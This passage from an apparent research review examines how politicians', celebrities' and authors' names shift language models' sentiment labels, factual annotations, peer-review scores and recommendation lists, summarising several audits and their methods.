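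Women averaged +0.075 and men −0.019, a gap of similar size (d = 0.989). Women made up 32% of the left-wing politicians in this sample but only 12% of the far-right ones, so some of the apparent political slant may be an effect of gender. Gender is unlikely to be the main cause, because in the 2025 study most of the political slant disappeared with fictional names of the same gender.

The slant also depended on the task. In the policy intent task, far-right politicians averaged −0.131, compared with +0.017 for everyone else, because models were more likely to choose "populism" or "lobbying" for them. In the leadership task, far-right politicians scored slightly higher than everyone else, at +0.017 against −0.003, a reversal that a sentiment test alone would have missed.

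### Synthetic and real sentences

Sentences written by a model might produce biases that real text does not. To check, Elbouanani and colleagues took existing collections of news sentences, tweets about politicians and fact-checked statements. They replaced the name in each text with a placeholder and had GPT-5.1 rewrite any text that contained clues to the person's identity. They then generated matching synthetic sentences, scored every name on both sets and correlated the two sets of scores.

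For politicians, the correlation ranged from 0.70 to 0.98 on news sentences and from 0.59 to 0.95 on tweets, depending on the model and language. On the fact-checked statements, which used the names of news sources, it ranged from 0.57 to 0.97. Models therefore tend to favour the same names in both kinds of text, which is good evidence that the ordering of names does not depend on GPT-5.1's writing style.

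The check is less informative about the size of the effect, because two sets of scores can correlate perfectly even if the scores in one are twice as large. GPT-5.1 had also edited some of the "real" sentences. The comparison included no real text for the leadership, policy intent and misconduct tasks, so their results come entirely from synthetic text.

### Model size and instruction tuning

Larger models showed more bias. Their absolute scores averaged 0.105, compared with 0.076 for smaller models. The effect is small (d = 0.293), but it agrees with the 2025 study, in which the largest Llama and Qwen models had a stronger slant than the smallest. Elbouanani and colleagues suggest that larger models may have more capacity to absorb implicit patterns in their training text.

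Instruction tuning reduced the average from 0.432 to 0.346 without changing which groups the models favoured. The reported d of 0.086 is negligible by the paper's own scale. The paper also gives the same two averages, but a d of 0.434, for how much scores vary between languages. One of these results may be a mistake, so the evidence that tuning helps is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The figures for model size and tuning also combine politicians with countries and companies.

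A reduction may occur because tuned models choose "neutral" more often, which gives them less opportunity to favour anyone. Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, collected 4,600 political posts by about 200 politicians in 23 countries and asked models whether they supported or opposed the posts. Instruction tuning raised the share of neutral answers from 3% to 22% in Google's Gemma 3 12B and from 0% to 11% in Llama 3.1 8B. This is only indirect evidence about how models label other people's text, because the models were asked for their own stance.

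### Naming the speaker

In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) tested whether a speaker's name changes the reaction to a message. They took 1,075 posts by the leaders of Spain's three main parties: Pedro Sánchez of the governing centre-left, Alberto Núñez Feijóo of the centre-right and Santiago Abascal of the radical right. They removed the leaders' and parties' names, then presented each post without an author and under each leader's name.

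OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b labelled the posts while playing 791 invented personas, each with a biography and a set of values. The label was +1 if the persona would support the post, 0 if neutral and −1 if the persona would reject it. Adding Sánchez's or Feijóo's name lowered the average label by 0.10, and adding Abascal's lowered it by 0.19. Between 65% and 70% of the labels stayed the same. With Abascal's name, 25% became less supportive and 10% became more supportive.

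These averages combine opposite reactions from left-wing and right-wing personas. The researchers had separately asked each persona to place itself on a left-right scale, and they left the answer out of the main task. The table gives the average effect of each name on each group.

| Personas | Sánchez | Feijóo | Abascal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −0.05 | −0.12 | −0.29 |
| Right | −0.13 | −0.05 | −0.07 |

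The same name can affect the same model's answers quite differently depending on the reader described in the prompt and the subject. On corruption, every leader's name reduced support in every group, while on other subjects the name of the ideologically closest leader had little or no negative effect.

It is debatable whether this counts as bias, since people also judge a message partly by who sends it, and the model was being used to imitate an audience. A clearer problem is that the model's associations with the politicians were out of date. Its ranking of the leaders matched that of right-wing respondents in every monthly Spanish survey from April 2022 to December 2024, but in only 4 of the 20 surveys after that, as Abascal gained on Feijóo. The model's training data ends in June 2024, which may explain the mismatch.

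Human annotators are also susceptible to such cues, but apparently less so than language models. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) examines how party labels affect the coding of political statements from Austria. It reports that adding the Green party's name raised the chance of a "positive" code by about 46 percentage points for language models, compared with 22 points for human coders in an earlier experiment. These are parties, not people, but the comparison is useful because few studies of named individuals include a human baseline.

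### Whether a new name changes the meaning

Like any name-swap test, these experiments assume that the right label does not depend on the name. Elbouanani and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may partly reflect knowledge of the world rather than unfairness.

The models' accuracy figures suggest that the text did not always determine the label. Their average F1 score was 0.84 for policy intent and 0.77 for sentiment, but only 0.55 for misconduct and 0.47 for leadership. Model error accounts for some of the low scores. But it is hard to write a sentence that makes someone's leadership clearly "good" and not "excellent", and if the text leaves two labels open, using what one knows about the person is not obviously wrong. Although a politician's record is relevant to their motives, the policy intent results are more convincing because those sentences usually made the intended label clear.

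The researchers also found that accuracy tended to be lower for politicians whose names had a strong effect in either direction. Accuracy for Navalny was 0.03 below average, and no politician's was more than 0.007 above it. This does not prove that the associations are unhelpful, because GPT-5.1 wrote the sentences and their labels without any particular person in mind. Knowledge about a real politician could hardly have improved the score.

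The Spanish experiment has more direct evidence that an implausible name can affect the result. In 46% of the posts, a clue ruled out at least one of the leaders, such as the writer speaking on behalf of the government. Yeste and colleagues found that a name lowered support by 0.07 to 0.09 when it was the true author's, but by 0.15 to 0.23 when it was implausible. The two sets contained different posts, so the difference may not be due to plausibility alone. Still, some of the apparent hostility to a politician may come from a mismatch between the politician and the message.

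### Groups and individuals

A gap between political groups is a fairly weak guide to any one member's score. If the scores followed a bell curve, a d of 0.961 would mean that a randomly chosen politician from the left and centre group would score higher than one from the right about 75% of the time. The reported averages imply a standard deviation of roughly 0.1 within the groups, so Trump's −0.87 is an extreme outlier that membership of the right cannot explain.

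For less famous politicians, the name may matter more than the person. Elbouanani and colleagues compared politicians by their pattern of results across all the sentences. Most of the closest pairs had the same or similar first names, such as Rafael Palacios and Rafael Aguilar. The politicians did not form clear clusters by ideology. The researchers think that a model with little information about someone relies on what it associates with the first name. Better-known politicians with similar views or styles, such as Jeremy Corbyn and Jean-Luc Mélenchon, still had similar results.

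This fits the earlier finding that models recognise some people much better than others. However, neither of the two large studies tested whether each model recognised each politician. The average for a party or alignment therefore mixes the effects of personal reputation with those of first names and nationality, in proportions that probably differ between politicians.

### Current commercial models

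Elbouanani and colleagues left out commercial models because of the cost. The 2025 study did include GPT-4o-mini, which labelled sentences significantly more positively with left-wing names than with far-right ones in all six languages. But the published test results for English and Chinese are identical, probably because of a copying error, so the finding is reliable for only five languages. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini was less willing to vote for the same motions when they were attributed to right-wing parties in the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. Both results suggest that the slant is not limited to open-weight models, but GPT-4o-mini is now an old and relatively weak system.

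In the study by Osman and colleagues, a newer commercial model, GPT-5.6 Luna, consistently supported 42% of the posts from Russian opposition politicians and 4% of those from the ruling bloc. This was not a name-swap test, though, and the two blocs write about different things. Content alone can produce large gaps. When gpt-oss-20b read the Spanish posts without author names, Sánchez's own posts averaged +0.47 and Abascal's −0.35, a much larger difference than any name produced.

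The best reason to expect smaller effects in current models comes from a test of factual labels. Wang and Song gave three current commercial models texts that contradicted what the models had learned about a famous person, and none ever chose the learned label. But a stated occupation is much less open to interpretation than a mixed account of someone's leadership. None of these experiments swapped politicians' names in an evaluative task on a current commercial model, so it is unknown whether the slant persists in that setting or how large it is.

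## Factual classification: what models add when the text gives no evidence

Researchers also use language models to record facts about people, such as the occupation or country given in each of several thousand news articles. When an article leaves the fact out, a model that recognises the name may fill it in from what it learned in training, and that label will usually be true.

In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song tested three commercial models on texts that contradicted what the models had learned about a famous person and on texts that left that information out.

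### How a true label can be invalid

The label "entertainment" was true of Sheryl Crow, but the sentence about her vegetable garden did not support it. GPT-5.6 Luna's reasoning nevertheless included the claim that "Sheryl Crow is identified as an entertainer".

Wang and Song call the missing property evidential validity. A label has it if and only if the text supports the label, regardless of whether the label is true of the famous person. This gives four possible combinations:

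| | True of the famous person | False of the famous person |
|---|---|---|
| Text supports the label | Valid and accurate | Valid, but the text is wrong or describes someone else |
| Text does not support the label | Memory shortcut | Fabrication |

Labels that a model fills in from memory can distort research even when every label is true. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often short profiles mention a person's job, and collects 1,000 profiles of famous people and 1,000 of unknown people. None of the profiles mentions a job. At the rate Wang and Song measured, GPT-5.6 Luna would record a job for about 170 of the famous people and none of the unknown people. The researcher would wrongly conclude that profiles of famous people mention jobs more often.

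The usual quality checks would probably miss this error. Nearly all of the 170 labels would match an encyclopedia, and human coders may recognise the same people and make the same mistake. A random sample would probably include few texts that name a famous person but leave out basic facts.

### The design of the experiment

Wang and Song started with the 1,000 most viewed biographies on English Wikipedia between October 2025 and October 2026. They removed five that did not describe an individual, such as one about a dynasty, which left 995 people. They took each person's occupation, country, age and gender from Wikidata and created 3,906 control names in total. The famous name and its controls then went into identical texts, of four kinds:

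| Kind of text | Example | Correct occupation label |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit contradiction | The person is a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg | The category for plumbers |
| Implicit contradiction | The person was born in 1968, fixes leaking pipes and lives in Winnipeg | The category for plumbers |
| No evidence | The person has joined a community choir and practises every evening | "Cannot determine" |
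| Consistent | The text gives the famous person's real attributes | The real occupation |

The prompt gave the same instructions as in the Sheryl Crow example. The size of a memory shortcut is

effect = share of texts given the remembered label with the famous name − share given it with the invented name

Because the texts are identical, the subtraction removes any general tendency to guess a common label such as "entertainment".

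The study had five stages and used 121,594 different prompts per model. The first stage asked about each name alone, the second used the texts above, the third presented the people as job applicants, and the fourth added pressure to the instructions. The fifth tested safeguards, including hiding the name, which eliminated the shortcuts. Wang and Song ran Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna in late October 2026, each at medium reasoning.

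They also guarded against chance findings. Before collecting any data, they set aside 695 of the 995 people. They explored the results for the other 300, wrote down ten comparisons per model with a predicted outcome for each, and fixed the analysis plan before looking at the results for the 695.

### Contradictory text and missing evidence

All three models had learned enough about the famous people to make the error. They recognised between 93% and 99% of them and, for those they recognised, gave the correct occupation more than 91% of the time and the correct age bracket at least 97% of the time.

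In the second stage, no model chose the remembered label when the text contradicted this knowledge. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got about 6% of occupations wrong when the text only implied them, but its errors did not match the famous person's real occupation, so they probably came from misinterpreting the clues.

When the text gave no evidence, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash still made no errors on occupation, age or country. GPT-5.6 Luna supplied the remembered occupation 17.0 percentage points more often for famous names than for invented ones (95% confidence interval 14.5 to 19.3). The difference was 14.9 points for age and 6.8 points for country.

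GPT-5.6 Luna gave 359 unsupported labels for famous names in this condition, and 354 of them (98.6%) were true of the famous person. All 67 countries it gave were correct, although when asked directly it had named the right country for only 87% of the people it recognised. The model may fill gaps mainly with the facts it is most confident about, which would make the errors even harder to detect.

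The effect on occupation was 17.2 points among the 947 people GPT-5.6 Luna recognised and zero among 14 it did not recognise. The zero is weak evidence by itself, because a model that filled in 17.2% of occupations at random would miss all 14 about 7% of the time. The lack of any effect from a shared first name or surname is stronger evidence.

Recognition does not explain why the model filled in some people's details and not others'. The effect was 30.7 points for people who had attracted steady attention on Wikipedia over the year, 18.0 for those with intermittent attention and 7.3 for those with a single one-month spike. Total page views made no clear difference. Li and Shi found the opposite pattern for recognition of news events. Lasting attention may therefore matter more for whether a model adds a fact than for whether it has learned it, though the two studies used different subjects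 and measures.

Wang and Song left gender out of their main measure because a first name signals gender no matter who has it. All three models often inferred gender from both famous and invented names, despite their instructions.

### How instructions increase the effect

In the fourth stage, Wang and Song repeated the test with an extra line in the prompt. In one version, they told the model to work as fast as possible. In another, they warned it that experts would check the labels and that annotators with low accuracy would be removed from the project. In a third, they offered a bonus for each label other than "cannot determine". The table shows the effect for GPT-5.6 Luna, in percentage points, when the text contained no evidence.

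| Attribute | Standard prompt | Speed | Threat | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 17.0 | 20.0 | 25.7 | 29.3 |
| Age | 14.9 | 16.8 | 23.1 | 27.4 |
| Country | 6.8 | 11.0 | 16.6 | 14.6 |

A reward for definite answers unsurprisingly produces more of them. The threat's effect is more worrying, because someone who wants careful work might well add such a warning. Wang and Song suggest that the model takes accuracy to mean factual truth. What it has learned about famous people is nearly always true, so a demand for accuracy would make it more likely to use that knowledge. Under the threat, about 97.6% of the unsupported labels were still true, so the researcher would see more labels filled in and almost no factual errors.

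The extra lines had almost no effect on the other two models, whose shortcuts stayed at or below 0.1 points. They also made almost no difference when the text contradicted the model's memory, and the rate of shortcuts in those texts stayed below 0.1% for all three models.

### Job applicants with famous names

The third stage tested whether a famous name could also affect a judgement. Wang and Song presented each text as a note about an applicant and asked for a rating from 1 to 10 of the applicant's suitability for a senior leadership role, "based only on the note". The sparse notes mentioned only hobbies and everyday events, such as baking bread or adopting a rescue dog.

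A famous name on a sparse note raised the average score by 0.28 points in Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.22 points in GPT-5.6 Luna. A rise of 0.28 could mean one extra point for about a quarter of the applicants, or a larger increase for fewer of them. Without a famous name, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave neutral applicants an average of 1.08, close to the minimum, and GPT-5.6 Luna gave them 4.70. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave almost everyone a 5, so the name had no effect on its scores.

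Merely mentioning a famous person could also change a score. In a sparse note, adding that the applicant had once briefly met a celebrity at an airport raised GPT-5.6 Luna's score for the applicant's leadership by 0.19 points. In a detailed note, the same sentence lowered the score by 0.25 points but raised the model's estimate of the applicant's income. These changes have no sensible justification, and applicants who write their own applications could easily add such a sentence.

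GPT-5.6 Luna filled in fewer facts in this stage than in the second. A famous name increased remembered occupations by 4.4 points on the sparse applicant notes, compared with 17.0 points in the second stage. Both kinds of text lacked evidence about work, but the notes had different content and their prompt asked for more judgements. The 17.0-point increase is therefore specific to one task, not a general rate for the model.

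### Results on the held-out people

Of the 30 tests on the held-out people, 29 came out as Wang and Song had predicted. This result is slightly weaker than it sounds, because they had predicted no difference in 19 of the tests. They had predicted an effect in the other 11 and found it in 10.

The main results changed little on the held-out people. GPT-5.6 Luna's effects were 16.3 points for occupation, 13.8 for age and 6.2 for country. The threat added 8.7 points to the occupation effect, and the reward added 14.2. Gemini 3.8 Flash's leadership effect also persisted, at 0.30 points.

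GPT-5.6 Luna's leadership effect fell from 0.36 points among the 300 people in the exploratory group to 0.15 in the held-out group, where it was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.14). An effect may well exist, but the full-sample figure of 0.22 is probably too high. The increase after an airport meeting was only narrowly significant (p = 0.042), while the associated increase in estimated income was much clearer. The drop in leadership scores on detailed notes was not among the predictions, so it remains an exploratory finding.

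Some limits apply to the whole study, and the held-out data do not remove them. The texts were very short, all the famous people were extremely well known, and each model answered each prompt only once. The scoring also counted an answer as a shortcut only if it exactly matched the Wikidata label, so it missed unsupported guesses at related occupations.

### Earlier research on memory and supplied text

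Most earlier studies examined what happens when a text contradicts a model's memory. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions that a model had answered correctly from a passage and replaced the answer in the passage. In one example, the passage stated that the United States had declared war on Taiwan in 1917, and the model still answered "Germany". They measured this tendency with a memorisation ratio:

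M = p(original) / [p(original) + p(substitute)]

Here p(original) is how often the model keeps the old answer and p(substitute) is how often it adopts the new one. A model that kept the old answer 20% of the time, adopted the new one 50% of the time, and gave some other answer 30% of the time would score 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or about 0.29.

Some of their models kept the old answer in up to 75% of cases, and larger models did so more often. Training on altered passages made the problem negligible. The models were small by current standards, and the researchers had fine-tuned them on question-answer sets. They tended to keep the old answer most often on questions from that fine-tuning.

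In a 2024 study that used fluently written counter-evidence, models followed the passage about 96% of the time, nearly the opposite result. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. If an experimenter changes only the answer in a passage, the other details may still fit the original answer and make the new one implausible.

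In Jeripity Venkata's own tests, newer models nearly always followed a single contradictory statement (99.1% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 98.4% for GPT-5.5 and 97.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash). But when the model had already given its own answer in the conversation, the rate fell to 85.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 84.0% for GPT-5.5, and models more often kept to the facts they had learned when the subject was popular. Asking a model who someone is before showing it a document could therefore produce different labels than showing it the document first.

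In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told six models to answer only from a passage. GPT-5.2 did about 31 percentage points worse when the passage implausibly contradicted its knowledge than when the passage agreed with it. This was the largest drop among the six, so a more capable model does not necessarily follow the text better.

The type of contradiction may explain why Wang and Song found no such problem. One of the implausible claims Sun and colleagues used was that a dance party created the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. A model cannot accept that claim without contradicting what it learned in training. But a plumber in Winnipeg can have the same name as a famous singer, so a model can accept a text about the plumber without contradicting what it learned about the singer. Wang and Song's result is good evidence that current models follow plain statements about an apparent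 namesake, but it does not show how they would treat a text that clearly describes the famous person and gets a fact wrong.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, found that 31 open-weight models varied widely in how much they relied on memory over the text. They gave each model a false statement, followed by a question about the same fact. When the statement gave the wrong sport for a named athlete, the models still answered with the sport they remembered 22% of the time on average, and larger models did so more often. In a test on capital cities, changing only the wording of the question shifted one model's reliance on memory by 95 percentage points. Further training after pretraining increased reliance on memory in one group of models and reduced it in another. The prompts did not tell the models to prefer the text, so these results show their default behavior, not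 their ability to follow such an instruction.

According to *Load-Bearing Context* (2026), tests of unanswerable questions go back at least to a 2018 dataset and consistently find that models answer confidently without enough information. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sorted questions by whether the supplied documents contained enough information for a definite answer. When the documents did not, leading models still answered correctly 35 to 62% of the time, and often answered wrongly instead of declining.

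Joren and colleagues counted a correct answer from memory as a success because they wanted a system to combine the documents with what the model knew. The same behaviour is an error in Wang and Song's task. They add a comparison with control names, which shows that knowledge of the person causes the extra labels.

### Why evaluative labels seem to behave differently

These results appear to conflict with the two audits by Elbouanani and colleagues, in which politicians' names changed the labels. The studies used different models, prompt instructions, types of label and measures of the effect.

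Differences in measurement explain only part of the gap. Elbouanani and colleagues' 2026 audit used the probability of each label, which can reveal changes that a count of final answers would miss. If a name lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.90 to 0.70, the audit's score falls even though the answer is still "positive". But the 2025 audit used final answers, and these still varied with the name in every model and language.

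The models are also hard to compare. The audits mostly used open-weight models, along with GPT-4o-mini, and required only a label. Wang and Song used newer commercial models with a reasoning setting and asked for a one-sentence reason. Newer models may be better at ignoring a name, but this is unlikely to be a complete explanation because GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.2 both had problems with memory despite clear instructions.

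The prompts differed in ways that probably matter. Wang and Song told the model to use only the text and let it answer "cannot determine". The audits did neither, and they repeated the politician's name on a separate line as the "target", which may have drawn attention to it. Elbouanani and colleagues found similar patterns across four versions of their prompt, which varied the label format and the number of examples. None of the four added a text-only rule or a way to decline, so the comparison cannot show whether either has an effect.

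The 2025 prompt included nine labelled examples, one of them a negative sentence about Marine Le Pen, who later received one of the lowest scores. That example could have lowered her score in that study, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because she still scored −0.52 in the 2026 audit, which replaced the names in its examples with a placeholder.

Wang and Song's applicant test gives the best evidence on whether a name's effect depends on the type of label, because the model gave factual labels and a leadership score for the same note. On sparse notes, a famous name did not make Gemini 3.8 Flash fill in any remembered occupation or age, but it did raise the leadership score. The model, prompt and text were the same, so they cannot explain the difference.

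Even this comparison is confounded, because the model could answer "cannot determine" for occupation but had to give a number for leadership. The name may have affected the leadership score because the judgement was evaluative or because the model could not decline. The reward's effect on GPT-5.6 Luna shows that discouraging "cannot determine" can increase the effect of a name, although the same reward had almost no effect on Gemini 3.8 Flash's factual labels.

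A name may matter most when the text leaves more than one answer open and the prompt requires the model to choose. The phrase "a 58-year-old plumber" states the occupation, so the model's memory of the person is unlikely to affect that label. It could more easily affect a choice between "good" and "excellent" leadership. Researchers could test this by giving current commercial models the audits' sentences with and without an instruction to use only the text, and with and without the option to decline. If names still changed the labels when the prompt included both the instruction and the option, the likely cause would be that the task calls for an evaluation.

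## Scoring and ranking: the effect of a known name

A known name can affect a ranking in two ways. When a user asks a model to score a piece of work with a name on it, the name can shift the score, but the text also informs it. When a user asks for a list of suitable people or papers without supplying any, the list cannot include people the model does not recall, however good their work is.

### Famous economists as authors

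Most evidence on scoring comes from academic peer review, in which experts judge papers submitted to journals or conferences. *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) attached different author details to 330 economics papers, three from each of 110 journals. Each paper had 27 versions. Ten had the name of a prominent economist (five men and five women), ten had a randomly generated name, six had a university affiliation, and one had no author information. Four models rated every version once, giving 8,910 ratings per model. The prompt told them to act as a reviewer for one of the top five economics journals and give a recommendation from 1 (definite reject) to 6 (accept as is).

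The table shows how much each kind of name changed the average rating, compared with the anonymous version.

| Model | Prominent men | Random male names | Prominent women | Random female names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | +0.393 | +0.085 | +0.289 | +0.103 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.401 | +0.014 | +0.347 | +0.029 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.230 | +0.029 | +0.181 | +0.040 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | +0.026 | −0.053 | −0.039 | −0.081 |

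Comparing prominent names with the anonymous version mixes the effect of fame with the effect of having any name, and the random names help separate the two. GPT-4o mini gave prominent men 0.393 points more than anonymous authors, but it also gave randomly named men 0.085 points more. Being a well-known economist therefore accounts for about 0.31 points of the increase. The paper's text describes the random names as having no detectable effect, but its results show significant increases for GPT-4o mini with both male and female names.

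For Claude 3.5 Haiku, comparing prominent names with random ones increases the measured effect rather than reducing it. Prominent men's names raised the model's ratings by a statistically insignificant 0.026, but random names slightly lowered them, so prominent men scored 0.079 above random men. The researchers did not test whether that difference is significant.

GPT-4o mini rated papers from journals ranked 51st to 75th about 0.30 points lower than papers from the top 25 journals. Adding a famous man's name raised a paper's rating by more than that.

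Prominent women gained less than prominent men in all three models that responded to fame. Random female names did no worse than random male names in those models, so a general penalty for women is unlikely to be the cause. The models may have learned more, or more favourable things, about the five men. Pataranutaporn and colleagues did not check whether the models recognised any of the ten economists.

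The random names belonged to nobody with an academic record, so the gap could reflect a preference for any known economist over a stranger. However, in an earlier version of the study that included lesser-known economists, the models rated prominent ones significantly higher. Some of the attributions must have been implausible, because the same ten names appeared on papers from journals as different as *Econometrica* and the *Journal of Wine Economics*. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the figures show that the effect can occur but are a poor guide to its present size.

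### The effect on human reviewers

Human reviewers also respond to famous names. In a 2022 field experiment by Huber and colleagues, which Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe, 3,300 potential reviewers received a finance paper that a Nobel laureate had written with a little-known junior researcher. Of the reviewers who saw the laureate's name, 22.6% recommended rejection, as did 48.2% of those who saw no name and 65.4% of those who saw only the junior researcher's name.

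An unknown name clearly hurt the paper with human reviewers, but random names barely lowered the models' ratings. It is harder to tell whether people or models respond more strongly to fame, because Huber and colleagues used one unpublished paper and the model experiment used 330 published ones. Even without author names, the models recommended rejection for fewer than 10% of the papers from ranked journals, so a famous name could do little to reduce the rejection rate.

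### Later studies of reviewing by models

Two studies from 2026 appear to contradict the economics experiment. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found no effect of author identity, and Lu, Luo and Yu (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, concluded that authors' standing did not explain the useful information in a model's scores. On the other side, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, found that models favoured authors with better credentials, and Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, found that even an ordinary first name could change a score. These studies tested quite different things:

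| Study | Models | Author information | Request in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macharla Vasu and colleagues | Nine, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | Invented people with a stated university, career stage or publication record | A conference review with a rating from 1 to 10 |
| Alharbi | Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral Large | Stated affiliations | A review with a score from 1 to 10 |
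| Lu and colleagues | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | The real authors, never changed | A referee report with several scores |
| Popov | Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon | A first name or a chatbot's name in the filename | One number from 0 to 10 for the quality of the writing |

None of these studies put a famous person's name on someone else's work, so none directly contradicts the economics result.

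Alharbi had two models, Qwen and Pixtral, score 165 submissions to a 2026 machine learning conference. Qwen's average score was 7.43 for anonymous papers, 7.44 with a prestigious affiliation and 7.38 with an invented, modest-sounding one. Pixtral's averages were just as close together. But neither model was very good at distinguishing good papers from bad ones. Given only the text, their average scores were between 7.0 and 7.2 for groups of papers that human reviewers had scored from 3.4 to 6.8. If a model's scores hardly vary with a paper's quality, their failure to vary with the author's affiliation is unsurprising, and a more discerning model might behave differently.

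Lu and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o's scores for 276 finance papers from 2024 conferences predicted which ones a leading journal would publish within two years. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 44% higher chance of publication, from a base rate of 6.5%. The association held after the researchers controlled for the authors' universities, publication records and editorial posts.

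This result does not rule out a bonus for famous authors. If a model's score were the paper's quality plus a bonus for fame, the controls would remove much of the bonus, and the rest of the score would still predict publication. The study could therefore produce the same result whether the bonus was large or zero. The researchers also checked whether the score worked differently for different kinds of authors and found no significant difference, but only 18 of the papers had reached a leading journal, too few to detect a subtle one. Their evidence supports the claim that the score depends on the paper's content, but the score could also depend on the author's name.

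Macharla Vasu and colleagues changed the author details on 252 papers submitted to a 2025 conference. In one test, the invented author had either 100 publications at top venues or none. The version with the well-published author received the higher rating in roughly 20 to 50% of comparisons, depending on the model, and rarely received the lower one. Models also tended to favour a senior researcher over an undergraduate. The prompt stated the author's record, so the model did not have to recall it. A famous name might have the same effect if the model recalled the person's record.

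Popov's study is useful mainly for showing why experiments on famous names need controls. He had each model score four of his own texts 152 times each under every filename. Texts with a person's name in the filename generally scored slightly higher than those called "Document", and typical effects were 0.1 to 0.2 points. Which name scored higher could depend on the text: Gemini 4 Argon gave "Chen" 0.24 points more than "Sergey" on an answer to an economics exam question, but 0.35 points less on an extract from a book. Neither first name identifies a particular person. Someone comparing a famous name with no name on a few documents could easily mistake such differences for an effect of fame, so tests of current models still need random names and many documents.

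The closest evidence on famous names in current models comes from Wang and Song's leadership rating task rather than a peer review task. A famous name raised scores by less than 0.3 points out of 10 in two of three models. The economics experiment found a much larger effect on a shorter scale, but the tasks are too different to show that the problem has shrunk.

### Choosing from a supplied list

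In ranking, unlike in scoring, a small preference can decide which item comes first. In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a research question and ten computer science papers and asked which one best addressed it. Each paper came with its title, its abstract, and what the researchers call authority signals: the venue, the citation count, and the authors' affiliations and h-indices. Keeping the titles and abstracts the same, they swapped the signals between high-authority and low-authority papers in one condition and inflated the signals of middling papers in another.

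Swapping the signals changed the recommendation in 39.2% of cases, and the rate ranged from 22.4% for GPT-5.4 to 63.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. These rates probably overstate bias, because the models' choices vary somewhat at random and the researchers report no baseline for that variation.

The shift in which papers the models chose is better evidence that they relied partly on the signals, because randomness alone would not consistently move recommendations from one group of papers to another. With the real signals, the high-authority papers received 52.1% of the recommendations and the low-authority papers received 11.8%. With the swapped signals, the same two groups received 32.5% and 20.2%.

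Inflating the signals had much less effect. Middling papers' share of the recommendations rose only from 20.8% to 22.8%. The strongest models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, chose the inflated papers slightly less often than chance would predict. These papers may have fitted the questions less well, which makes chance an imperfect benchmark, but the results give little evidence that inflated credentials made these models more likely to recommend a paper.

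In a pilot with three small models, venue had the greatest weight (0.35), followed by the authors' median h-index (0.29), their highest h-index (0.19), citations (0.14) and affiliation (0.03). The study did not separate the effect of an author's name from that of the h-index printed beside it. The researchers' check on what they call author identity grouped authors into bands of h-index, so it does not measure whether a model recognised any of them.

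Jinadu and colleagues count a changed recommendation as bias because the question was about relevance. They accept that it would not be bias if the user had asked for highly cited work. Many real requests fall between these cases. For example, a student who asks for "the best paper on attention" may well want an influential one.

### Lists produced from memory

When a user asks for experts or papers without supplying candidates, the model has to recall them before it can compare them. The chance that a person appears on the list is

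P(listed) = P(recalled) × P(chosen, if recalled)

Suppose two equally qualified researchers each have a 50% chance of being selected once the model recalls them. If the model recalls one in 80% of its answers and the other in 10%, they will appear on 40% and 5% of its lists. Even a fair comparison between the recalled candidates would not remove this gap.

This kind of recall is also harder than the recognition that NameRank measures, because a model asked for experts is given only the field and must produce the names.

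Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Recommended?*, asked models to name from memory 50 important papers in each of four fields of AI, including reinforcement learning. They compared the answers with reference lists they had compiled from citation counts and expert judgement. They measured recall, the share of the reference list that the model produced, and precision, the share of the model's suggestions that counted as correct.

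| Model | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 24.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 15.2% |
| GLM | 4.3% | 3.2% |

Even the best model left out about three-quarters of the reference papers, although people discuss these fields constantly online. The researchers also tried interdisciplinary topics, such as AI in healthcare, but dropped them because most of the papers the models suggested did not exist. The models are old and had no search tool, and experts would disagree about which 50 papers belong on the list. The exact percentages therefore matter less than the general point that a model's pool of candidates can be much smaller than the field.

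A small pool is not necessarily skewed by gender, race or country. When Tian and colleagues asked language models for important scholars, they found no evidence that the models disproportionately recommended men, white scholars or people from developed countries.

A language model's list of experts may be skewed towards people who are already prominent. In *Whose Name Comes Up?*, a 2025 audit, Barolo and colleagues compared lists of experts from six open-weight models with records from the American Physical Society and OpenAlex. Jinadu and colleagues summarise the result for physics as a preference for senior, highly cited researchers. This is reasonable if the user wants the most eminent physicists, but it is a problem for a journal editor who needs a competent reviewer, because many suitable reviewers are junior and the editor will not see who was left out.

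### Lists produced with a web search

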